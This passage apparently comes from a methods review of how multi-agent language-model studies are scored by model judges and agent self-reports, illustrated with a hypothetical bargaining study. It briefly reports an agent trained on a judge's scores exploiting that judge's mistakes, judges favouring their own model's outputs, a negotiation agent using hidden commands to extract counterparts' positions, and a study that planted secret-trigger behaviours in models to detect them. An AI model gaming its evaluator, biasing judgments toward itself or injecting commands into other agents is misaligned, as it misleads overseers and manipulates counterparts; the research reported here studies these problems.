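score = (D × I × (1 − V) × E)^(1/4)

D is how well agents shared what they should, I is how well they asked for what they needed, V is the rate of serious privacy violations, and E is how quickly they learned what they needed. If D, I or E is zero, as when nobody learns anything, the whole score is zero. A privacy violation has much less effect, because V is the number of violations divided by the number of private facts. One violation among ten private facts makes V 0.1 and lowers the score by less than 3%.

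The score also depends on whether the formula is applied before or after averaging. With basic prompting, GPT-4o averaged 0.438 for D, 0.153 for I, 0.092 for V and 0.159 for E. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.31, but YS and colleagues report 0.15 because they applied the formula to each scenario and then averaged the results. Both procedures are legitimate, but one result is about twice the other, so researchers need to report which procedure they used.

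Averaging over agents can even create a trend. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, tested teams of agents on six kinds of task, including coding, building in the game Minecraft, Werewolf and bargaining. A language model watches each team, records when it reaches a milestone, and notes which agents contributed. The team's score is

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where n₁ is the number of milestones to which the first agent contributed, N is the number of agents and M is the number of milestones. A single agent that reaches every milestone scores 100%. Seven agents that also reach every milestone, but divide the work so that each milestone has one contributor, score 1/7, or 14%. Zhu and colleagues found that this score fell as they increased the number of agents from one to seven, and attributed the fall to the growing complexity of working together. Some of it may simply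 be the result of dividing by N.

### How closely the scores match people's

Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters by having crowdworkers score 200 episodes on the same seven scales. Several people rated each agent without knowing whether a model or a human had played the part. Agreement among them was moderate, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.503. This version of kappa assumes that raters guessing at random would choose each label equally often, however many labels there are, so it may give a higher figure for agreement on rare events than Cohen's kappa would.

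The researchers then correlated GPT-4's scores with the average human scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Scale | Range | Models playing the roles | Humans playing the roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
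| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | Not reported |

GPT-4's scores agreed well with human scores on goal completion, although a correlation of 0.71 means that they account for only about half of the variation in the human ones. Goals are relatively easy to check, since a buyer who wanted to pay $80 either did or didn't. Agreement was much weaker on secrets and social rules, where GPT-4 often gave higher scores than people did. This may be partly because violations were rare. The models' average scores for secrets were between −0.14 and −0.07 on a scale that goes down to −10, so a handful of episodes would have determined the correlation. But studies of deception usually aim to detect this kind of rare misconduct, and a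 judge that scores too leniently will miss some of it.

When humans played the roles, the correlation fell on four of the six scales for which Zhou and colleagues report it. If they had checked the judge only on conversations between models, they could have drawn the wrong conclusions about how people and models compare. They conclude cautiously that GPT-4 can replace human raters on some scales when models play the roles, and on goal completion when humans do.

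YS and colleagues got better agreement by asking narrower questions. Two of the researchers checked their judge's decisions on individual items in 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of them correct. The figure was 99.1% for whether agents had shared the right information, but only 82.1% for privacy violations, because the judge sometimes counted the mere mention of a topic as a leak, even though the prompt explicitly told it not to. YS and colleagues describe this as erring on the safe side, which is reasonable for catching every leak but a problem for estimating how often leaks happen. The reviewers also saw the judge's decisions when marking them correct or incorrect, so they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have reached on their own.

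Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a second judge from another developer, rescored 360 of the transcripts. It ranked the 12 combinations of model and prompting method in much the same order as the first judge (rank correlation 0.92). This agreement supports the study's comparisons between methods more than it supports the violation rates.

A judge's answers to broad questions about teamwork are harder to validate. *MultiAgentBench* has a model read the team's messages and plans and rate communication and planning on five-point scales. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20. In Minecraft, teams running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of any model, 75, but completed almost none of the task, scoring 0.21 out of 100. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that good coordination can't make up for a lack of skill at the task.

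That may be right, but the coding results are harder to explain this way. There, the ranking of the five models by coordination was the exact reverse of their ranking by task score:

| Model | Task score in coding | Coordination score in coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 76.2 |

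The second and third models differ slightly in coordination before rounding. Perhaps models that are weaker at programming have to talk more, or perhaps the judge rewards messages that sound cooperative whether or not they help. Five models are too few to tell. Zhu and colleagues still call coordination a good indicator of task performance, saying that the same model scored highest on both in three scenarios. Their table shows this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf, and in bargaining a language model also supplied the task score.

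### Agents trained on the judge's score

A judge that agrees well with people may stop doing so once agents are trained to score well with it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, tested this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They generated new social tasks, collected conversations, and had GPT-4 rate how well each agent achieved its goal. They chose this scale because GPT-4 agreed with people best on it. They trained Mistral-7B first on highly rated conversations between GPT-4 agents, and then on highly rated conversations of its own.

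Wang and colleagues then compared the trained model with GPT-4 on 14 difficult tasks.

| Who scored goal completion | Trained model | GPT-4 as agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 5.71 | 5.89 | 0.18 |
| Human raters | 4.29 | 5.25 | 0.96 |

GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored the small trained model nearly as high as the GPT-4 agent, while people rated it almost a full point lower than that agent. The judge gave both agents higher scores than people did, by 1.42 points for the trained model but only 0.64 for the GPT-4 agent. The gap between the judge's scores and people's scores had also widened as training went on.

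Human raters found the trained model much more believable than the original Mistral-7B, better at maintaining relationships and more respectful of social rules. But its progress towards GPT-4 looked greater than it was, because its training had included the judge's mistakes. The agents in the bargaining study receive no such training, but a milder version of the problem could arise if the researchers tried many prompts and kept the one whose agents the judge rated most honest. They would then need to check the judge again on conversations from that prompt.

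### Labelling why a team failed

Many studies also classify what went wrong. They use a failure taxonomy, a list of named failure types with definitions, and a judge labels each transcript with the types it shows. A well-known example for teams of agents is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). It lists 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result.

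*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build and test a shorter list. The researchers gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that one model could usually solve alone. They then split each puzzle's information between two copies of the same model, which had to solve it by exchanging messages. The "collaboration tax" is the difference between the solo and paired scores. A program calculates it from the answers, so the main result doesn't depend on a judge. The researchers used a judge only to help explain why the pairs did worse.

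To find candidate explanations, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what had gone wrong in 700 failed conversations, without suggesting any types of failure to it. Software grouped the descriptions into 16 clusters by wording. The researchers then sorted the clusters into four stages, using a linguistic theory of how speakers establish common ground. The categories therefore depend on both the data and the theory, and another team might have sorted the same clusters differently.

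For each conversation, the judge answers one yes-or-no question per stage. Four experts answered the same questions about 100 conversations, half of them failures. The values below measure the experts' agreement with one another using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and the judge's agreement with the majority of experts using Cohen's kappa.

| Question | Among the experts | Judge and expert majority |
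|---|---|---|
| Could every claim be traced to information that an agent had? | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Did an agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Did the agents combine both views before the decisive claim? | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before accepting it? | 0.57 | 0.51 |

On the first question, the judge agreed with the majority of experts much more than the experts agreed with one another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the experts had different thresholds for calling a claim unfounded, and that a majority vote evened out the differences. The judge did worst on the last question.

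Separate questions also let the judge give a failed conversation several labels or none. The judge found problems at two or more stages in 67% of failed conversations and at no stage in 13%. Assigning each failure to exactly one category would have hidden both results.

A label can be accurate and still not identify the cause. In the transcripts, failing to combine the two views was the strongest single predictor of a large collaboration tax. Once that was known, whether the agents reworked the answer seemed to add nothing to the prediction. Sun and colleagues then tested the four stages by adding an instruction for each to the agents' prompt, which recovered about 38% of the lost performance. Without the instruction to combine views, the other three still recovered 36%. Without the instruction to rework the answer, the other three recovered only 10%. The margins of error are wide, at ±13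 to 14 percentage points, but reworking the answer seems to have mattered most in the experiment, even though it looked redundant in the labels.

### When people and the judge disagree about the cause

Beesetty's study examines in detail what can go wrong with failure labels. Its transcripts show single models solving maths problems, so it is not direct evidence about teams of agents, but the labelling procedure is the same. Twelve models attempted word problems in 11 languages and failed 1,546 of 2,316 usable attempts. A single judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, read each solution alongside the correct answer and quoted any evidence of several types of failure.

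Beesetty was mainly interested in "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. In another type of failure, "reasoning drift", a solution starts correctly but a later mistake spreads through the rest. The judge could find evidence of both, but Beesetty's software gave each failure only one label. It tested the types in a fixed order and kept the first that matched.

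When collapse came first in the order of failure types, it was the most common failure in all 12 models. When Beesetty put drift first, drift was the most common in 11 of them. Half of all failures contained evidence for more than one type, nearly always these two, so the order determined which label those failures received. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, even though the judge's verdicts were identical each time. Readers of a paper that reported only one of these figures could not have known how much the result depended on the order.

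Beesetty next asked native speakers of all 11 languages to review 179 of the solutions. They and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but their agreement on whether a wrong answer showed collapse was barely better than chance (kappa 0.093). The judge labeled 66% of these wrong answers as collapse, while the reviewers labeled 37%.

This could have meant that collapse was too vague for anyone to apply. To find out, Beesetty had a second group of native speakers label the same failures independently. Beesetty then reran the same judge model with the instructions the human reviewers had received.

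| Comparison | Failures compared | Kappa for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First and second human reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Original judge and first reviewers | 121 | 0.074 |
| Original judge and second reviewers | 121 | 0.094 |
| Judge with human instructions and first reviewers | 106 | 0.537 |
| Judge with human instructions and second reviewers | 106 | 0.636 |

The reviewers agreed well with one another, so people could apply the concept. The judge could also apply it once it had the same instructions. With the original prompt, the judge's kappa with the same reviewers was only 0.147 on the 106 failures in the last row.

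Beesetty identifies four differences between the two sets of instructions. The original prompt defined collapse more broadly, as dropping something that the model had "noticed or invented". The judge had to look for every type of failure in every solution, which may have encouraged it to find some. The prompt included no example, while the reviewers had one. The judge also had to work from the reference answer. We can't tell from the study which difference mattered most. The new instructions allowed the answer "unclear", which the judge gave for 26 of 142 failures, and the kappas exclude those cases. Everyone who agreed had seen the same example, so they may have shared an unusually narrow idea of collapse.

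Checking the original judge against another model would not have revealed the problem, because two models given the same flawed prompt can make the same mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original prompt, agreed with the original judge at a kappa of 0.333 but with the two groups of reviewers at only 0.064 and 0.090.

Some of the disagreement came from the test problems rather than the judge, much of it from two problems about dogs and their puppies. The English version mentioned "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The models solved the problems as translated and got 11%, while the answer key, which followed the English, gave 89%. The judge recorded most of these as failures of reasoning. The human reviewers mostly did not, and one of them pointed out that the text never mentioned spots. When Beesetty set aside the round of tests with these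 two problems, the judge found collapse in 57% of failures and the reviewers in 48%. Kappa was still only 0.18, so the judge could come fairly close to the overall rate while often choosing the wrong cases.

A bargaining study can contain the same kind of fault. Suppose a mistake in the setup gives some buyers a limit of $35 when the seller can't accept less than $40. No deal is possible, but a judge that must explain every failed negotiation will still attribute the failure to an agent's stubbornness or dishonesty. Beesetty recommends checking the individual cases behind a lopsided disagreement between judge and humans before reporting it as a rate. Reading a few of those failed negotiations alongside both agents' instructions would be enough to find the mistake.

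## Agents' reports about themselves and their counterparts

Researchers can also question the agents themselves. In the bargaining study, they might ask a buyer between turns how low it thinks the seller will go, or ask after the deal how satisfied it is and how honest the seller was. A language model's only record of an episode is what its prompt contains, so questioning an agent means sending the model that agent's instructions, the messages it saw and any notes it kept, followed by the question. If the researchers have discarded the reasoning the model wrote before each message, its answer to "Why did you say $48 was your limit?" is a new interpretation of the transcript.

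What could show an answer to be wrong depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example from the bargaining study | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the game | What was the seller's last offer? | The log |
| Confidence in an answer | How likely is it that your estimate of the seller's limit is within $2? | The share of such estimates that are right, over many episodes |
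| Trait or feeling | How cooperative are you? How satisfied are you? | For a trait, behaviour in other episodes. For a feeling, no known record |
| Rating of another agent | How honest was the seller? | The seller's instructions, if the question is about false claims. For a general impression, only other raters' impressions |

Nothing in the log can confirm a buyer's claim to be satisfied. Researchers can only check whether the claim stays the same when they reword the question, and whether it predicts anything, such as whether the buyer would choose the same seller again.

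### Keeping the questions out of the game

Asking agents questions during a game can change how they play afterward. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged this risk in *WOLF*, where players label their own statements during the game. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, avoided it by keeping their questions out of the prompts that agents played from. Their agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After every match, Tonini and Galke used a separate prompt to ask about the rules, the state of the game and the opponent. One question was whether the opponent mostly played tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

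Keeping the questions separate from the playing prompts mattered because the questions used loaded words such as "forgiving", which could have influenced later moves. The playing prompts called the two moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting that one was nicer.

Researchers can score agents' reports against the log, but they must prepare the answer key carefully. If neither player ever defects, an opponent playing tit for tat leaves the same record as one that always cooperates. The key must also follow the rules the agents were given. Tonini and Galke's paper illustrates the game with a table in which two defectors get nothing, but the prompt gives them one point each.

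Tonini and Galke tested three small open models, of which Phi-4 and Qwen3 answered more accurately than Cogito. As the researchers had predicted, those two also cooperated most when teams competed and agents played both teammates and rivals. Cogito cooperated slightly more when agents played only rivals (59% of moves versus 55%). Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well. Three models are too few to establish that, but it is sensible to check whether agents understood the rules before interpreting their choices as cooperative or selfish.

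The bargaining researchers could do the same in the middle of an episode by copying the buyer's conversation, asking the question only in the copy, and letting the original continue. Using a new copy for each question would also keep one answer from influencing the next.

### Confidence in an answer

Suppose a buyer estimates the seller's limit at $42, and the researchers want to know how sure it is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes a way to find out without asking it for a number. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". Large models were fairly well calibrated on this measure, so answers with a P(True) of about 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Results improved when the prompt also showed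 several of the model's other answers to the same question.

Researchers still use this method, but results vary by model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a version of it on multiple-choice science questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points for the small model Phi-2, but 32 to 34 points for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Size alone doesn't seem to explain such differences. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared P(True) with other self-evaluation methods on five models, from a very small one to a frontier one, and found no systematic relationship between a model's size and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

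P(True) requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Without that access, researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) did this with 15 models and 200 questions. Two models were better calibrated than the human tester, but several models did worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

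A common measure of these errors is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability of being right, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. Suppose 100 buyers each claim an 80% chance that their estimate of the seller's limit is within $2, and 50 of them are right. Their Brier score is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34. If they had all said 50%, the score would have been 0.25.

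Even a very capable model can be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 62%, but it settled about 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The selection probably widened the gap, since a model that picks problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated. The same bias would arise in a bargaining study that let agents choose which deals to pursue and asked about their confidence only in those.

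*Blind Spots* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit agents. Before each task, the researchers show the model only the instructions and ask it five times to estimate its chance of success. They average the answers and compare the result with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. But a buyer's chance of reaching a deal also depends on the seller, so an agent may be well calibrated against one group of sellers and badly calibrated against another.

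### Reported traits and actual behaviour

Many studies give agents a personality questionnaire, often one measuring the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that personality psychologists distinguish self-reports from ratings by people who know the person and from direct observation of behaviour. These questionnaires provide only self-reports, so their value for predicting an agent's behaviour depends on how well the answers match what the agent is observed to do.

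In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' reports about themselves with their behaviour. The models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). The researchers used human studies to predict the direction of the link between each trait and each task. For example, they might expect a more agreeable model to be more sycophantic.

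Only about 24% of the links between models' self-reports and their behaviour were statistically significant, and just 52% of those ran in the expected direction, where guessing would give 50%. The self-reports were therefore somewhat related to behaviour, but a researcher could not have used a model's description of itself as agreeable to predict whether it would be more or less sycophantic. Some larger models did better, but only Qwen3 235B, which matched the expected direction 82% of the time, was clearly above chance. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

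Han and colleagues also told models to adopt a personality, as many multi-agent studies do. Telling them to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on their sycophancy. Researchers who tell half their seller agents to be agreeable therefore can't use a questionnaire to confirm that the instruction changed how those agents bargain.

### Narrower questions

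Broad traits only weakly predict specific actions in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Largely the same team therefore tried more specific questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They used the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game it was about to play, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They tested 11 models on four tasks, varying settings such as the system prompt and the randomness of the output, and measured whether each model's answers and behaviour changed together.

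When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. That is within the range found in people. The best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07 on the other three tasks, which was indistinguishable from zero. Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
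|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy because the questions had changed the behaviour. A model's sycophancy after answering them barely correlated with its sycophancy in a fresh conversation (−0.02). Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link once the conversations were separate. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models stating a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this from research on people who try to suppress their biases.

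In the honesty result, "honesty" means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether that confidence stays consistent on review. The result doesn't show that a seller's stated intention to be truthful in the bargaining study predicts whether it will lie about its costs. Asking sellers about honesty just before they negotiate might also make them behave more honestly. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking in a separate conversation when the aim is to predict behaviour in deployment.

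Asking more specific questions doesn't always make self-reports better predictors of behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. Each situation offered two courses of action, one supporting the original statement and one opposing it, so the self-report and the behaviour concerned the same thing. Across 25 models, self-reports predicted recommendations poorly. For instance, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended impulsive actions. Advising a user is different from acting for oneself, but this result is a good reason to check narrower questions for each behaviour, promising as they are.

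Another approach is to train a model to describe itself. Earlier work found that models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned in training, but do much worse when it appears only under rare conditions. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, gave copies of one model seven such hidden behaviours, such as replying in French after a secret marker. They then trained a small add-on for each copy that made it describe what it had learned. The method detected all seven. An earlier add-on, trained once for use on many models, missed some completely, and in those cases more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model did not have. Failed self-reports can therefore be confident and specific. The new method requires the model's weights and training data. It also targets behaviour learned in training, whereas the bargaining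 agents get their goals from a prompt.

### Rating a counterpart

Negotiation researchers often ask people how they feel about a finished negotiation. One standard questionnaire measures "subjective value", which covers satisfaction with the outcome, one's own conduct, the process and the relationship. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) used it in a competition between language-model agents. They recruited 253 people to write the agents' instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether. Afterwards the agents answered the questionnaire, and the ratings an agent received from its counterparts counted towards its ranking.

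Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the model was rating its own conduct under different instructions. To test whether people would respond similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations against the agents and fill in the same questionnaire. The agents' and humans' ratings correlated at 0.54. The researchers take this as a sign that their findings carry over to negotiations between people and AI, including the finding that agents with warmer instructions leave their counterparts more satisfied.

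The correlation is good evidence that the agents' ratings contain some information about how people experience a negotiation. A developer with 50 candidate prompts could reasonably use such ratings to choose a few for testing with people. But a correlation of 0.54 means one set of ratings accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other. Each point in the researchers' graph is one human participant, so the correlation doesn't show how closely a person and an agent would agree about a single negotiation. The researchers also don't report how well two people would agree, which would show how much room for improvement there is. The human data were still incomplete, with fewer than ten negotiations per agent on average, whereas the researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100.

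Another, simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that the agents' ratings mostly reflected whether they reached a deal. About 68% of the chair negotiations ended in one. After accounting for how warm and dominant the instructions were, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.14 points across all the negotiations, but only 0.15 among those that ended in a deal. The amount of value that agents won varied almost as much among the deals as it did overall, so an agent that accepted a poor price reported nearly the same satisfaction as one that got a good price.

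The ratings seem mostly to reflect whether a deal closed, which the log already records. People presumably also prefer a deal to a failed negotiation, and this shared preference could produce much of the 0.54 correlation. Calculating the correlation for successful negotiations alone would help settle this. The effect of warmth follows the same pattern. In the chair negotiations, ratings were about half a point higher overall with the warmest instructions than with the coldest, but only about 0.02 points higher among deals.

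One result suggests the ratings may contain more than this. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands to make its counterparts reveal their positions, and their ratings placed it in the bottom 4% of the competition. The counterparts may have been responding to how it treated them, but it may also have reached fewer deals. The bargaining study should at least report satisfaction separately for episodes with and without a deal. Otherwise, a private channel that only helps agents close more deals will appear to improve their relationships.

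### When several models rate one another

Margalit and colleagues designed their study to separate some of the influences on peer ratings. In the main experiment, the 12 models wrote the 420 questions themselves and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The final ranking used the 55,440 scores that models gave one another's answers. The models also scored the answers with authors' names visible or hidden, and in random or fixed order.

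Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, though a few showed no gap or a negative one. Part of the gap may be self-preference, but part may come from how harshly or leniently a model scores in general. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 8 and its peers give them 7.5. If that model also scores everyone else half a point higher than other judges do, its general leniency explains the whole gap. Showing the authors' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Hiding the names only partly removes this influence, because a model may still recognise an author's style.

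Some models judged much more harshly than others, and those whose answers received higher scores tended to be harsher judges (the correlation between the average score a model gave and the average it received was −0.685). Adjusting for severity hardly changed the ranking, with no model moving more than two places, because every model scored every other and so each faced nearly the same mix of harsh and generous judges.

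A bargaining study where each seller gets a rating from only one buyer would lack this protection. If the buyers run on different models, a seller whose buyer tends to give low ratings will look worse. The researchers could assign buyer models at random and in equal numbers to the two halves of the study. They could also subtract each buyer model's average rating, if all the buyer models met similar sellers.

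Peer scores are also less reliable for single answers than for averages. The models' average peer scores correlated closely with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, but when one of the researchers rated 540 answers to questions the models had written, those ratings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the peer scores. Leaving out self-scores doesn't make raters impartial either, because an agent can still raise its own rank by giving its rivals low marks.

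### Similarity judged by the models

Agents can also rate how similar another agent is to themselves, and researchers can compare this rating with a calculated measure of similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when they learn that the other player is similar to them. A player who expects a similar player to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate, since both will then probably cooperate.

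The researchers ran five models on four benchmarks covering moral choices, personality, decision theory and very difficult exam questions. They measured the similarity between models in two ways. One was a formula, usually the share of questions on which two models gave the same response. The other was to show one model the other's answers and reasoning and ask it how similar the two models were. The judging model did not see its own benchmark answers, so it had to work out what it would have said.

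Nearly all the scores were high, between 62% and 99%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where the formula found much less agreement but the models still judged themselves highly similar. The formula's scores depended mainly on the benchmark, while the judged scores depended mainly on which model was judging. The judged scores fell when the researchers showed only the answers, without the reasoning, so the models may have been treating familiar-sounding reasoning as a sign that they would reach the same conclusions.

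The choice of measure strongly affected play. Each player gets one point if both defect and two if both cooperate. With the formula's scores from the exam, players averaged 1.02 points, so they almost always defected. With the judged scores, they averaged 1.62. A study could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether similarity leads these models to cooperate, depending on which measure it used.

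However, more cooperation doesn't show that the judged scores are more accurate, because some models also cooperated when the researchers told them that a high similarity score came from random coin tosses. The formula doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but it measures agreement on exam questions, which may be a poor predictor of how two agents will treat each other. To test whether similar agents reach fairer deals, the bargaining researchers might do better to measure how often the two make the same offer from the same position.

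### Asking a model whether it is believable

Researchers who simulate towns, social media sites or whole societies often want to show that their agents behave like people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 such studies. Subjective validation was the only main method in 22 of them, and 15 of those used no other validation. Subjective validation includes judgments by researchers, crowdworkers and language models, as well as informal claims that a simulation resembles a known social pattern. They name five studies in which a language model made at least some of the judgments. At its worst, they write, the practice amounts to "simply asking an LLM to evaluate its own believability".

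Using the same model to play the agents and judge them is a problem because its assumptions about how people behave shape both the agents' conduct and the verdict on it. A model that writes unusually polite hagglers may well rate polite haggling as realistic. Larooij and Törnberg report that when studies did compare model text with human text, the model's responses were longer, more polite and more articulate.

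Some researchers defend model judges by arguing that they do as well as human judges. Larooij and Törnberg reply that this counts against human judgment, since untrained people are poor at recognising AI-written text. Their objection is fair when researchers use believability as evidence that a simulation reproduces how people act, but it seems too strong when a study measures how people perceive the agents, because the study then needs people's impressions.

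For that purpose, Larooij and Törnberg argue, researchers must validate the features that the result depends on. A simulation of how a social media algorithm spreads posts needs agents that react to posts at the times and in the ways that people do, but realistic wording may not matter. To draw conclusions about human negotiators from the bargaining study, its researchers would need to compare the agents' offers, concessions and deal rates with those of people bargaining under the same rules, with and without a private channel.

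## When the judge and the agents are the same model

If a judge gives high scores to agents running on its own model, it may be biased, or the agents may have done well. Self-preference is the part of the score that the output's quality doesn't justify, so researchers can't measure it from the judge's scores alone.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked and scored all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. Results for four of the judges follow.

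| Judge | Comparisons in which it preferred its own answer | How much higher it ranked its own answer than the other judges did | How much higher it scored its own answer than the other judges did (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 places | 0.02 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 places | −0.75 points |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 places | 0.64 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 places | 0.00 points |

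Opus 5 preferred its own answer almost every time, but the other judges also ranked its answers about second on average. Opus 5 could therefore rank them only about one place higher, and it did. The two Qwen models usually preferred a competitor's answer, so counting wins would make them look unbiased, but they still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

Scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher, presumably because it scored the competing answers even more harshly.

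### The comparison that isolates self-preference

To separate bias from both quality and general strictness, researchers can compare two gaps:

self-preference = (judge's score for own output − judge's score for other output) − (independent score for own output − independent score for other output)

Suppose the bargaining researchers run extra episodes in which half the sellers use another developer's model. The judge and a group of people then score each seller's honesty from 0 to 10.

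| | Sellers on the judge's model | Sellers on the other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 7.5 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| People | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

The judge scores sellers that use its own model 1.2 points higher than the other sellers. People also score them higher, by 0.8 points, so the judge's self-preference is 0.4 points. Comparing only the judge's score for its own model (7.5) with people's score for it (6.6) would give 0.9 points, which is too high because the judge also scores the other sellers half a point higher than people do.

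*K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific requests, makes the same calculation using other model judges as the independent standard. This is cheaper than hiring people, but the other judges can also be biased. An answer key is the best standard where one exists. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their figures show how much each judge differs from the others but not which judge is right.

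When a judge chooses between two answers, it can't be generous to both, so a simpler comparison works. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 such choices from four families of open models. It first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 percentage points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4 points), but these figures closely tracked the quality of each family's answers (correlation 0.95). The paper then compared the support each family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other judges. By this second measure, Qwen and Yi had the same bias of 7.6 points, and all four families fell between 3.4 and 8.4.

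### Recognition, familiarity or merit

One possible cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed a model two summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

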